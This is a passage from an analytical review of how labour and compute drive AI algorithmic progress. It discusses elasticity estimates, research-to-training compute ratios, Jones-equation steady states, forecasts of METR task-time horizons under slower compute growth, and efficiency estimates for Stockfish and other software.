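Whitfill and Wu see merit in each version. Their data are better for raw compute. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ enormously. This test is weaker than it seems, because they calculated research compute from training compute. An error in a lab's training compute for some year therefore affects both sides of the equation, which would make training compute look important even if it had no effect on research.

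Whitfill and Wu also report that their results are qualitatively similar in every robustness check. This is true of the near-frontier estimates, which range from −0.77 to 0.13, but the raw-compute estimates are less robust. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with σ on either side of 1. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which would make labour and compute slight complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

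### Is research compute always a third of training compute?

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the one-third ratio is the coarsest part of the data. The ratio also fixes one of that version's two inputs, the number of near-frontier experiments, at the same value for every lab in every year.

Later evidence suggests that the ratio is far too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, including $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly classed as training and an estimated $2 billion for research. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's "training" category seems to cover much more than final runs. The training figures that Whitfill and Wu divided by three cover only final runs.

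OpenAI isn't unusual in this respect. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives figures for the speech model Moshi and cites earlier figures for the language model BLOOM.

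| Developer or model | Final training's share | Other R&D compute per unit of final training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption for all four labs | 75% | 0.33 | Whitfill and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 9.4 | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | 3.4 | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | 7.1 | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo models before Olmo 3 | about 50% | about 1 | Morrison and colleagues |
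| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 4.6 | Morrison and colleagues |
| BLOOM (part of the project) | 31% | 2.2 | *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* |
| Moshi | under 4% | over 24 | *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* |

The company figures overstate experiment compute somewhat because they include synthetic data generation and unreleased models. They also measure dollars, and Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. But no plausible correction would bring OpenAI's 9.4 down to 0.33.

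Surprisingly, this error is harmless if it is constant. If the true ratio was always 9 instead of a third, research compute was 27 times as large as assumed in every year. This changes the constant in the regression and leaves σ alone. A ratio that drifts over time is a real problem, as we can see by changing the growth of experiment compute in the earlier example:

| Ratio of experiment to training compute over the decade | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
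|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 3 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 2 | 0.5 |
| Falls tenfold | 1 | 1 |

The Olmo models are the only case here with figures from two generations, and their ratio of development compute to final training compute rose from about 1 to 4.6. It may have risen by more, since *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reports that final training took two thirds of the compute for the earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to extra training stages, each needing its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and more than 91% of the compute for each later stage.

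Frontier labs added similar stages over the same period, so their ratios probably rose too. If so, correcting the data would widen the gap between the two estimates of σ, and better measurement of research compute alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement. But the Allen Institute is a small developer, and none of the four labs has a published series. Labs can also move chips between uses quickly. Epoch AI's figures put R&D at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts R&D at roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

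### How much weight does compute have?

Other studies assume a σ of 1 and estimate γ, the weight of compute in research effort. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson did this in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), using 136 computer vision experiments from the 2010s and early 2020s. They measured each new model's improvement over the baseline models researchers were using at the time. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network to score each team from its publication record. In their pooled estimates, 1% more compute went with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital went with 0.28–0.30% faster progress.

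This implies a weight of about a third for compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that research of this kind would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. However, they measure the compute used to train the published model. A larger training run can improve a model's accuracy without any new idea, so the estimate mixes the effect of experiment compute (E) with that of training compute (T).

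Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, get a weight of only 0.20. They took it from the accounts of American R&D organisations, where about 80% of value added goes to employees. This weight explains a long-run pattern in their data: computing resources doubled every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. (Growth in compute, multiplied by 0.20, gives one doubling of output for every five of compute.)

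The fit is impressive given that Douglas and Verstyuk didn't choose the weight to match the data, but there are two reasons not to apply the weight to frontier labs. First, performance on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers and patents. Second, they assume that AI always used the same fraction of the country's computing resources, but they note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

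Frontier labs' budgets imply a much larger weight on compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving its models. Compute therefore made up at least 59% of its combined spending on compute and staff. The share was 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, or about 70% at each after subtracting final training runs.

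Compute therefore seems to take a larger share of research budgets at today's labs than it did in earlier computer vision research, although the methods differ too much to measure the trend precisely. Whitfill and Wu's data also show a rising share. This rise is evidence against a fixed Cobb-Douglas weight, but as the example above shows, it doesn't determine whether σ is above or below 1.

### The compute behind individual discoveries

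A more direct approach is to examine the compute behind particular ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, had used or built on. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs.

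Some famous ideas needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all modern language models, ran on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these, such as methods for splitting a training run across many chips, still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

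Among the innovations that used substantial compute, the number of operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If useful experiments had a fixed size, this number wouldn't have grown at all. If they had to be a fixed fraction of the frontier run, it would have grown as quickly as training compute, which rose four- to fivefold a year according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The actual growth lies in between and implies that compute per innovation rose roughly in proportion to T^0.6.

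Suppose the compute *required* for a useful experiment also grows this way. In the previous section's running example, with σ and λ both at 0.5, a tenfold rise in training compute would then cut the flow of ideas to about 63% of its old level, compared with 43% if the required compute grew in proportion to training compute.

But researchers may have used more compute just because they had more. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022). Researchers facing such a cap could have found ways to use less compute, so the share that could have been made under it is probably higher. This is fairly good evidence that research can adapt to scarce compute, at least in the early stages of an idea.

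However, Barnett counts only the compute used for each innovation's original paper, which leaves out unpublished failures and later tests at larger scale. Those later tests are the near-frontier experiments that may be the bottleneck. The survey also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 1% of training compute or 90%.

### Why have hardware and software improved at similar rates?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Gains from better algorithms were about 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. Grace suggested treating these estimates as optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

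Language models show a similar pattern. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Barnett reports from earlier work, it doubles about 1.6 times a year, while training compute doubles about 2.2 times.

One possible explanation is that experiments are the bottleneck. Researchers may always have plenty of reasonable ideas but only enough hardware to test some of them. Software progress would then follow hardware progress, and adding researchers (or AI systems doing their work) would achieve little without more chips.

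Larger computers may instead make existing ideas more useful. Some algorithms have high overheads or help only in large models, so researchers may adopt them once the hardware can support them. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI argues that much of the measured efficiency gain in language models may come from scaling up a few such innovations. If so, the relevant input is training compute, and more experiments wouldn't produce the same gains.

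Hardware and software could also improve at similar rates without hardware having any effect on software. Suppose developers divide a growing budget between them so that the last dollar spent on each is equally productive. In a steady state, spending on both then grows at the same rate, and each improves at that rate multiplied by its own returns to investment. If the returns are similar, so are the rates of improvement. This explanation is incomplete because it gives no reason why the returns should be similar.

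Epoch AI also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, on which labs have been spending heavily. It notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year with little growth in training compute. This counts against the view that the gains come mainly from larger training runs, but it is compatible with experiment compute being a bottleneck, since labs' total compute was still growing rapidly.

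These explanations imply different outcomes if chip supplies stopped growing. Software progress would slow quickly if experiments are the bottleneck, but might continue if the similarity comes from budgets. Because hardware and software have grown together for decades, the correlation between them is weak evidence for putting compute in any particular place in the equation.

### Randomising labour and compute

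Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to their own research teams. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Random assignment would make a team's budget independent of everything else that changes as a lab grows.

The trials would need large differences between teams. With equal weights and λ at 0.5, doubling a team's labour while holding its compute fixed raises the flow of ideas by 15% if σ is 0.5 and by 21% if σ is 2. Research output is so variable that a lab would struggle to tell these two increases apart. With ten times the labour, the increases are 35% and 108%, which would be much easier to distinguish.

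Few labs would give a team ten times as many people just for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute, which a lab could increase tenfold at short notice. But the result would depend on the AI system, since one that is good at coding but bad at choosing experiments might run short of compute sooner than human researchers would. Teams would also have to keep their findings from each other during the trial, because a discovery by one team could help all of them.

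An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up from doubling both equals the product of the speed-ups from doubling each alone. If labour and compute are complements, doubling both gives a larger speed-up than this product. But with σ at 0.5, the speed-up from doubling both is 1.41 and the product is 1.33, and managers' guesses seem unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal such a small gap.

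Randomly assigning compute budgets alone also wouldn't show whether research depends on raw compute or on near-frontier experiments, because the two forms of the equation are equivalent when the frontier model stays the same size. A lab could distinguish them by giving teams the same labour and compute but asking them to improve models of different sizes. If teams working on larger models made less progress, this would support the near-frontier form. The result would be convincing only if the largest models were close to the frontier, and only a few companies have enough compute for that.

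## How fast do algorithms improve when research inputs grow steadily?

Without such trials, researchers mostly infer the returns to research, r, from growth rates, using the Jones equation. In that equation, if research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually does too, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### Deriving the steady state

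Let g_A be the growth rate of A (that is, Ȧ/A) and g_R the growth rate of research effort. The growth form of the Jones equation is then

g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = ln θ + λ · ln R − β · ln A

The rate of change of ln R is g_R and the rate of change of ln A is g_A, so differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

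Rising effort pushes growth up, while rising A pulls it down if β is positive. If g_A is low, the push is stronger and growth speeds up. If g_A is high, the pull is stronger and growth slows down. They cancel when

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If effort triples every year, A also triples every year when r is 1, and grows ninefold every year when r is 2.

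This result doesn't depend on the level of effort. If two labs share no ideas and one has ten times the research effort of the other, the larger lab's algorithms will be 10^r times as efficient, but both labs will improve at the same pace as long as their efforts grow at the same rate. A one-off increase in effort therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. If a lab suddenly doubles its effort and λ is 0.5, g_A jumps by 41% and then gradually returns to its old value, leaving A 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been.

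### How long does convergence take?

We can find the speed of convergence by rewriting the equation in terms of 1/g_A, which is proportional to the time A takes to double:

d(1/g_A)/dt = β − λ · g_R · (1/g_A)

The gap between the current doubling time and its steady-state value shrinks at the constant rate λ · g_R. Half of the gap disappears in

half-life = ln 2 / (λ · g_R)

β affects the steady growth rate but not how quickly A's growth approaches it.

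Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition in their forecast of AI progress, on the grounds that compute is growing so fast that the half-life is "on the order of months". If labour doubles and compute quadruples every year, and the two have equal weights, effort grows 2.8-fold a year. The half-life is then about 8 months for a λ of 1 and 16 months for a λ of 0.5. In their model only experiment compute counts, and if it quadruples every year, the half-lives are 6 and 12 months. Their estimate is therefore about right for a high λ and somewhat too short for a low one.

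Halving the growth rate of effort doubles the half-life, to 12 or 24 months in their model, so they understate the effect of a compute slowdown when they say it would make the half-life slightly longer. Suppose A was tripling every year and its steady-state growth drops to 1.7-fold a year. With λ at 0.5, A would still be growing 2.3-fold a year one year after the change, and 2.1-fold a year after two years.

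Ignoring the transition adds little error to a long-range forecast. If training compute also goes from quadrupling to doubling every year, doing so overstates the eventual delay to a given level of effective compute by about 5 months when λ is 1 and 11 months when λ is 0.5.

### One history, four forecasts

The steady-state formula makes r easy to calculate, but the result depends on what counts as effort. Suppose that every year, for a long time, a lab's research labour has doubled, its experiment compute and training compute have each quadrupled, and A has tripled. Its effective compute, A × T, has therefore grown 12-fold a year. In the table, labour and compute have equal weights wherever both appear, and the bottom row combines labour with the number of near-frontier experiments, E/T, in Cobb-Douglas form.

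Now suppose the growth rate of both kinds of compute halves, so that they double every year instead of quadrupling, while labour grows as before. The last two columns show the new steady state.

| What counts as effort | Yearly growth in effort before the slowdown | Implied r | Yearly growth in A after the slowdown | Yearly growth in effective compute after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2.0-fold | 1.58 | 3.0-fold | 6.0-fold |
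| Experiment compute only | 4.0-fold | 0.79 | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Labour and experiment compute (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.8-fold | 1.06 | 2.1-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Labour and near-frontier experiments | 1.4-fold | 3.17 | 3.0-fold | 6.0-fold |

All four versions fit the history perfectly, because r adjusts to make up for any difference in the growth of effort. A value of r is therefore meaningful only with the definition of effort used to estimate it. An analyst who used the bottom row's r of 3.17 in a model with raw compute would predict that A had been growing 27-fold a year, instead of the actual threefold.

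The top and bottom rows give the same forecast because E/T stays constant before and after the slowdown, so effort grows only through labour. The forecasts would differ if the lab stopped enlarging its frontier model but kept quadrupling its experiment compute. Progress would then stay at threefold a year if only labour counts, but would rise to 27-fold a year if near-frontier experiments count. A 27-fold rate is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt either the equal weights or the assumption that experiments must keep up with the frontier.

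Steady algorithmic progress is also evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution. If labour and compute grow at different rates, only Cobb-Douglas gives an exact steady state. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input increasingly limits research effort. In the near-frontier version, that input is the number of experiments, which has not grown in this example, so effort approaches a ceiling and the growth rate of A falls towards zero even without a slowdown in input growth. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate of σ, which was close to zero, is therefore hard to reconcile with years of steady algorithmic progress, unless β is also close to zero or labs have become much better at learning from small experiments.

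### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues apply the compute-only version to METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's total compute for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate over a similar period.

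Their model also assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that experiments and training each take a constant fraction of total compute. In a steady state, this gives

growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth of total compute

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. More compute helps once through larger training runs and again, r times as strongly, through better algorithms. Since the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, ε must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

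The forecast needs only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, not separate values for ε and r, so an error in r can't affect it, but a wrong choice of inputs can. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour in Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of about two thirds and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and they conclude that labour makes little difference. The table gives a similar cut of 43% for its Cobb-Douglas row, but only 28% for labour alone and for near-frontier experiments, so their conclusion depends on how labour is added.

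Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should therefore rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. For most of the models, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. This rose to 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size.

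The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, which at this slope takes about 14 times as much effective compute each year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for algorithmic progress. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

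Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are not much evidence. The line also flattens somewhat at the top. A constant ε is also consistent with all four rows of the table, so the test supports the link between effective compute and time horizons but not the assumption that only compute drives research.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. These imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. The model then predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer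 still, and the one for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

### Time horizons since the forecast

Compute growth was expected to slow only from about 2028, so the forecast for 2026 was that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months. It has grown faster. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), METR's February 2026 update put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 6.6 hours. At the old pace, going from 6.6 to 14.5 hours would have taken eight months, but the two models were released only two months apart.

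A single comparison like this is noisy. GPT-5.3-Codex, released by OpenAI on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 6.5 hours. METR's measurements have also become harder to make as models approach the limits of its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But longer series also show faster progress. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, and growth in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

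These results weaken the premise that the horizon grew at a constant rate, though they don't test the prediction about slower compute. If horizon growth sped up while compute growth didn't, past data don't give a single fixed ratio between the two to extrapolate from. An early acceleration would also shorten the predicted delays. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is three and a half doublings from 14.5 hours. Even at the old pace, models would reach it in early 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins.

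### How fast are inputs and efficiency growing?

Cunningham and colleagues collect recent estimates of the growth rates used in the steady-state formula. Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, although this includes people who don't do research. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate from the first half of 2026. The estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year is harder to update, because there are few figures for models released since 2024.

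For algorithmic efficiency, a widely used 2024 estimate is that A triples every year in pretraining. Estimates that also cover later training stages range from 3.5-fold, the figure from Whitfill and colleagues, to tenfold. Small models show much slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations per model. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If these factors multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. (How much measured progress depends on scale is a question of its own.)

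Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for labour, experiment compute and A, which gives an r of 1. Because labour and compute grow at the same rate, this result depends only on whether the experiment input is measured as raw compute or as the number of near-frontier experiments. If that number stayed flat and had half the weight, the same growth in labour and A would imply an r of 2.

The estimate of r depends just as much on the growth rate of A. With effort tripling every year, r is 0.6 if A grows 1.9-fold a year, 1 if it triples, and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Recent growth rates are therefore compatible with r on either side of 1, even if we assume that research was in a steady state when people measured them.

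### Did pretraining leave its steady state in 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which includes an unusually long record of the company's pretraining progress. Pachocki argues that labs should track how well their models predict text after pretraining, and use the results to agree on safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, and lower is better. A summary on overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models.

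In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

At first sight, this looks like a sharp break from steady growth. But loss depends on effective compute, A × T, so the data can't tell us how much of the change came from better algorithms. The sevenfold figure also says as much about the slow years as about the fast ones. Suppose OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year before 2026, as in the table's example, and each doubling lowers the loss by the same amount. A sevenfold acceleration would require effective compute to grow by a factor of 12^7, or 36 million, every year. If it had been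 growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be 17-fold, which is fast but not absurd. (In practice each doubling lowers the loss by less than the previous one, so the required growth is even higher.)

Pretraining at OpenAI therefore probably improved unusually slowly before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use much more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits this timing.

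On this account, researchers may have been finding ideas at a steady rate while the models that used them came out in a burst. The loss of released models would then be a poor guide to A over a year or two, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. Pachocki doesn't expect a slowdown, and says that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

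There are also doubts about the data. Mowshowitz notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into units. Data from other labs could help. In December, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But to separate A from T, the labs would also need to publish each model's training compute.

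### Different measures speed up at different times

Pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve by trying tasks and getting feedback. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

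As a result, the two kinds of measure give different dates for when progress accelerated. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat, while the loss began falling faster in 2026. An analyst who defines A by the compute needed to reach a given loss would conclude that OpenAI's algorithms hardly improved for three years, whereas defining A by the compute needed to reach a given capability score would show them improving faster than ever.

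*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) discusses METR's November 2026 assessment that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI assistance, while growth in its training compute had not sped up. In the compute-only model, progress can stay twice as fast only if compute grows twice as fast. The assessment therefore counts against that model, unless growth in Anthropic's experiment compute sped up even though growth in its training compute didn't.

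In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation, observing that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up of about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The coding agents of 2024 were too weak to explain the first, which coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The second might be the same change arriving later at Anthropic. If so, both labs gained from a productive new area of research, and we can't attribute Anthropic's faster progress to extra research labour. In the Jones equation, this would be a rise in θ, the constant that sets the overall speed. A one-time rise in θ boosts growth only temporarily, just as a one-time rise in effort does.

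### Is research effort still growing steadily?

The strongest evidence against a steady state is the growth in research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI said that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That is one doubling every 27 days. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at public prices, grew at a similar pace.

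Cunningham and colleagues say that this implies much faster growth in research effort. Their calibration still has effort tripling each year, because AI inference is probably still a small part of research spending and their figure for A dates from 2024. How much a hundredfold rise in inference's share of spending adds to research effort depends on how large that share is now. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.

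Suppose a lab raised the share of its research spending that goes to running AI researchers from 0.1% to 10%, with total spending and prices unchanged. The spending-share formula gives a contribution to research effort of 0.5% with the initial share throughout, 58% with the final share throughout, and about 10% with the share updated as it grows. If the lab freed the money by taking chips from experiments, and was choosing its inputs well, the lost experiments would cancel most of the 10%.

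The hundredfold figure is good evidence that the mix of inputs is changing quickly, but weak evidence about how fast total effort is growing. Effort could still have risen a great deal if the AI researchers became more capable, which a compute share doesn't measure. Greater capability is presumably why OpenAI gave them more compute. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own researchers, OpenAI says they are writing more code and running more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

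If effort really is accelerating, dividing g_A by g_R underestimates r, because A takes time to respond. Suppose effort had been growing 2.8-fold a year, with A tripling each year, λ at 0.5 and r at 1.06, and that effort suddenly starts growing eightfold a year. After six months, A would be growing about fourfold a year, rising toward ninefold. An analyst who assumed a steady state at that point would calculate an r of 0.66. In a slowdown, the same method overestimates r, because A's growth still reflects the earlier, faster growth in effort. Correcting the bias requires separate values of λ and β and a record of how effort changed from month to month. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending for the inference part of that effort.

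## Are machine learning ideas getting harder to find?

Separate values of λ and β are scarce. Most studies of software estimate only their ratio, r, which leaves φ undetermined. Because β equals λ/r,

φ = 1 − λ/r

An r of 0.5 is consistent with both "fishing out" (λ = 1, φ = −1) and "standing on shoulders" (λ = 0.4, φ = 0.2). Both cases give the same long-run growth.

When r and λ are positive, φ must be below 1, because φ = 1 − λ/r. Even an r above 1 therefore does not mean that software progress would accelerate with a research team of fixed size, which requires a φ above 1. But if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort grew in proportion to A, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Much of the work on r for software is done with this threshold in mind.

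### A noisy version of the equation

The founding estimates for software come from Erdil and colleagues, who start by solving the Jones equation. Between two dates,

A₂^β − A₁^β = β · θ · (R^λ added up over the period)

If we measure progress by A^β, it depends only on accumulated R^λ, so raising effort works like speeding up a clock. Real progress is less regular than this, and Erdil and colleagues therefore let each tick of the clock deliver a random amount. In the simplest version,

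dA/A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ · dt + s · A^(−β/2) · R^(λ/2) · dW

The first term is the Jones equation. In the second, dW is a random fluctuation that averages zero, and s sets its typical size. If a lab speeds up the clock fourfold, it makes four times as much progress on average, with fluctuations twice as large. Given enough data, an analyst can search for the values of θ, β, λ and s that make the actual history most likely. But the form of the noise is partly a guess, and choosing a different form can change the estimates substantially.

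### Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has unusually good records. Its developers measure the playing strength of new versions in Elo points, the standard chess rating, and they know roughly how many points extra computing time adds. Erdil and colleagues used this to convert ratings into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling, which gave them 255 measurements of A. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

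| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

On these figures, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by 28% if testing stays constant. φ is 0.52, so past work made each test more productive in absolute terms even as percentage gains got harder. The estimate of r is just over one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out a value above 1.

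The simple method from the previous section, dividing growth in A by growth in effort, gives a very different r of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. The two results can differ this much because Stockfish was probably far from a steady state. With λ at 0.39 and effort growing 23% a year, closing half of any gap between the current and steady-state doubling times takes nearly eight years. The fitted r implies a steady-state growth rate of about 19% a year, so Stockfish was still in a period of easier gains.

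This is the best single estimate for software, and Epoch AI gives it more weight than the others. But a completed test requires both a developer's idea and computer time, so Fishtest's count is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers. We can't use it to predict what would happen if a lab had ten times as many researchers but the same computers.

Erdil and colleagues also couldn't rule out some reverse causation. People may run more tests when the program seems ready for a breakthrough, or when progress has stalled, and these two effects would bias the estimate of λ in opposite directions. Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network for evaluating positions. The fitted model allows for sudden jumps, but ones that large were rare in its simulated histories.

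### One growth rate per field

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. These were computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that determine whether a logical formula can be made true). They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on each subject.

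One growth rate can't determine four unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference. They began with broad assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated them on the single observation. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals for r.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | r | λ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.41 | 0.02 |
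| Reinforcement learning, 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.48 | −0.02 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 2.14 | 0.35 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.26 | −0.29 |

All four medians for r are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. That field also has the weakest measure of progress. Erdil and colleagues based it on a source's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law.

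The estimates of λ and φ are very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, and the one for φ from −3.1 to 0.78. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas, which is hard to reconcile with any crowding among researchers. The method also assumed from the start that β is positive, so it could not have produced an estimate of φ of 1 or more in any field.

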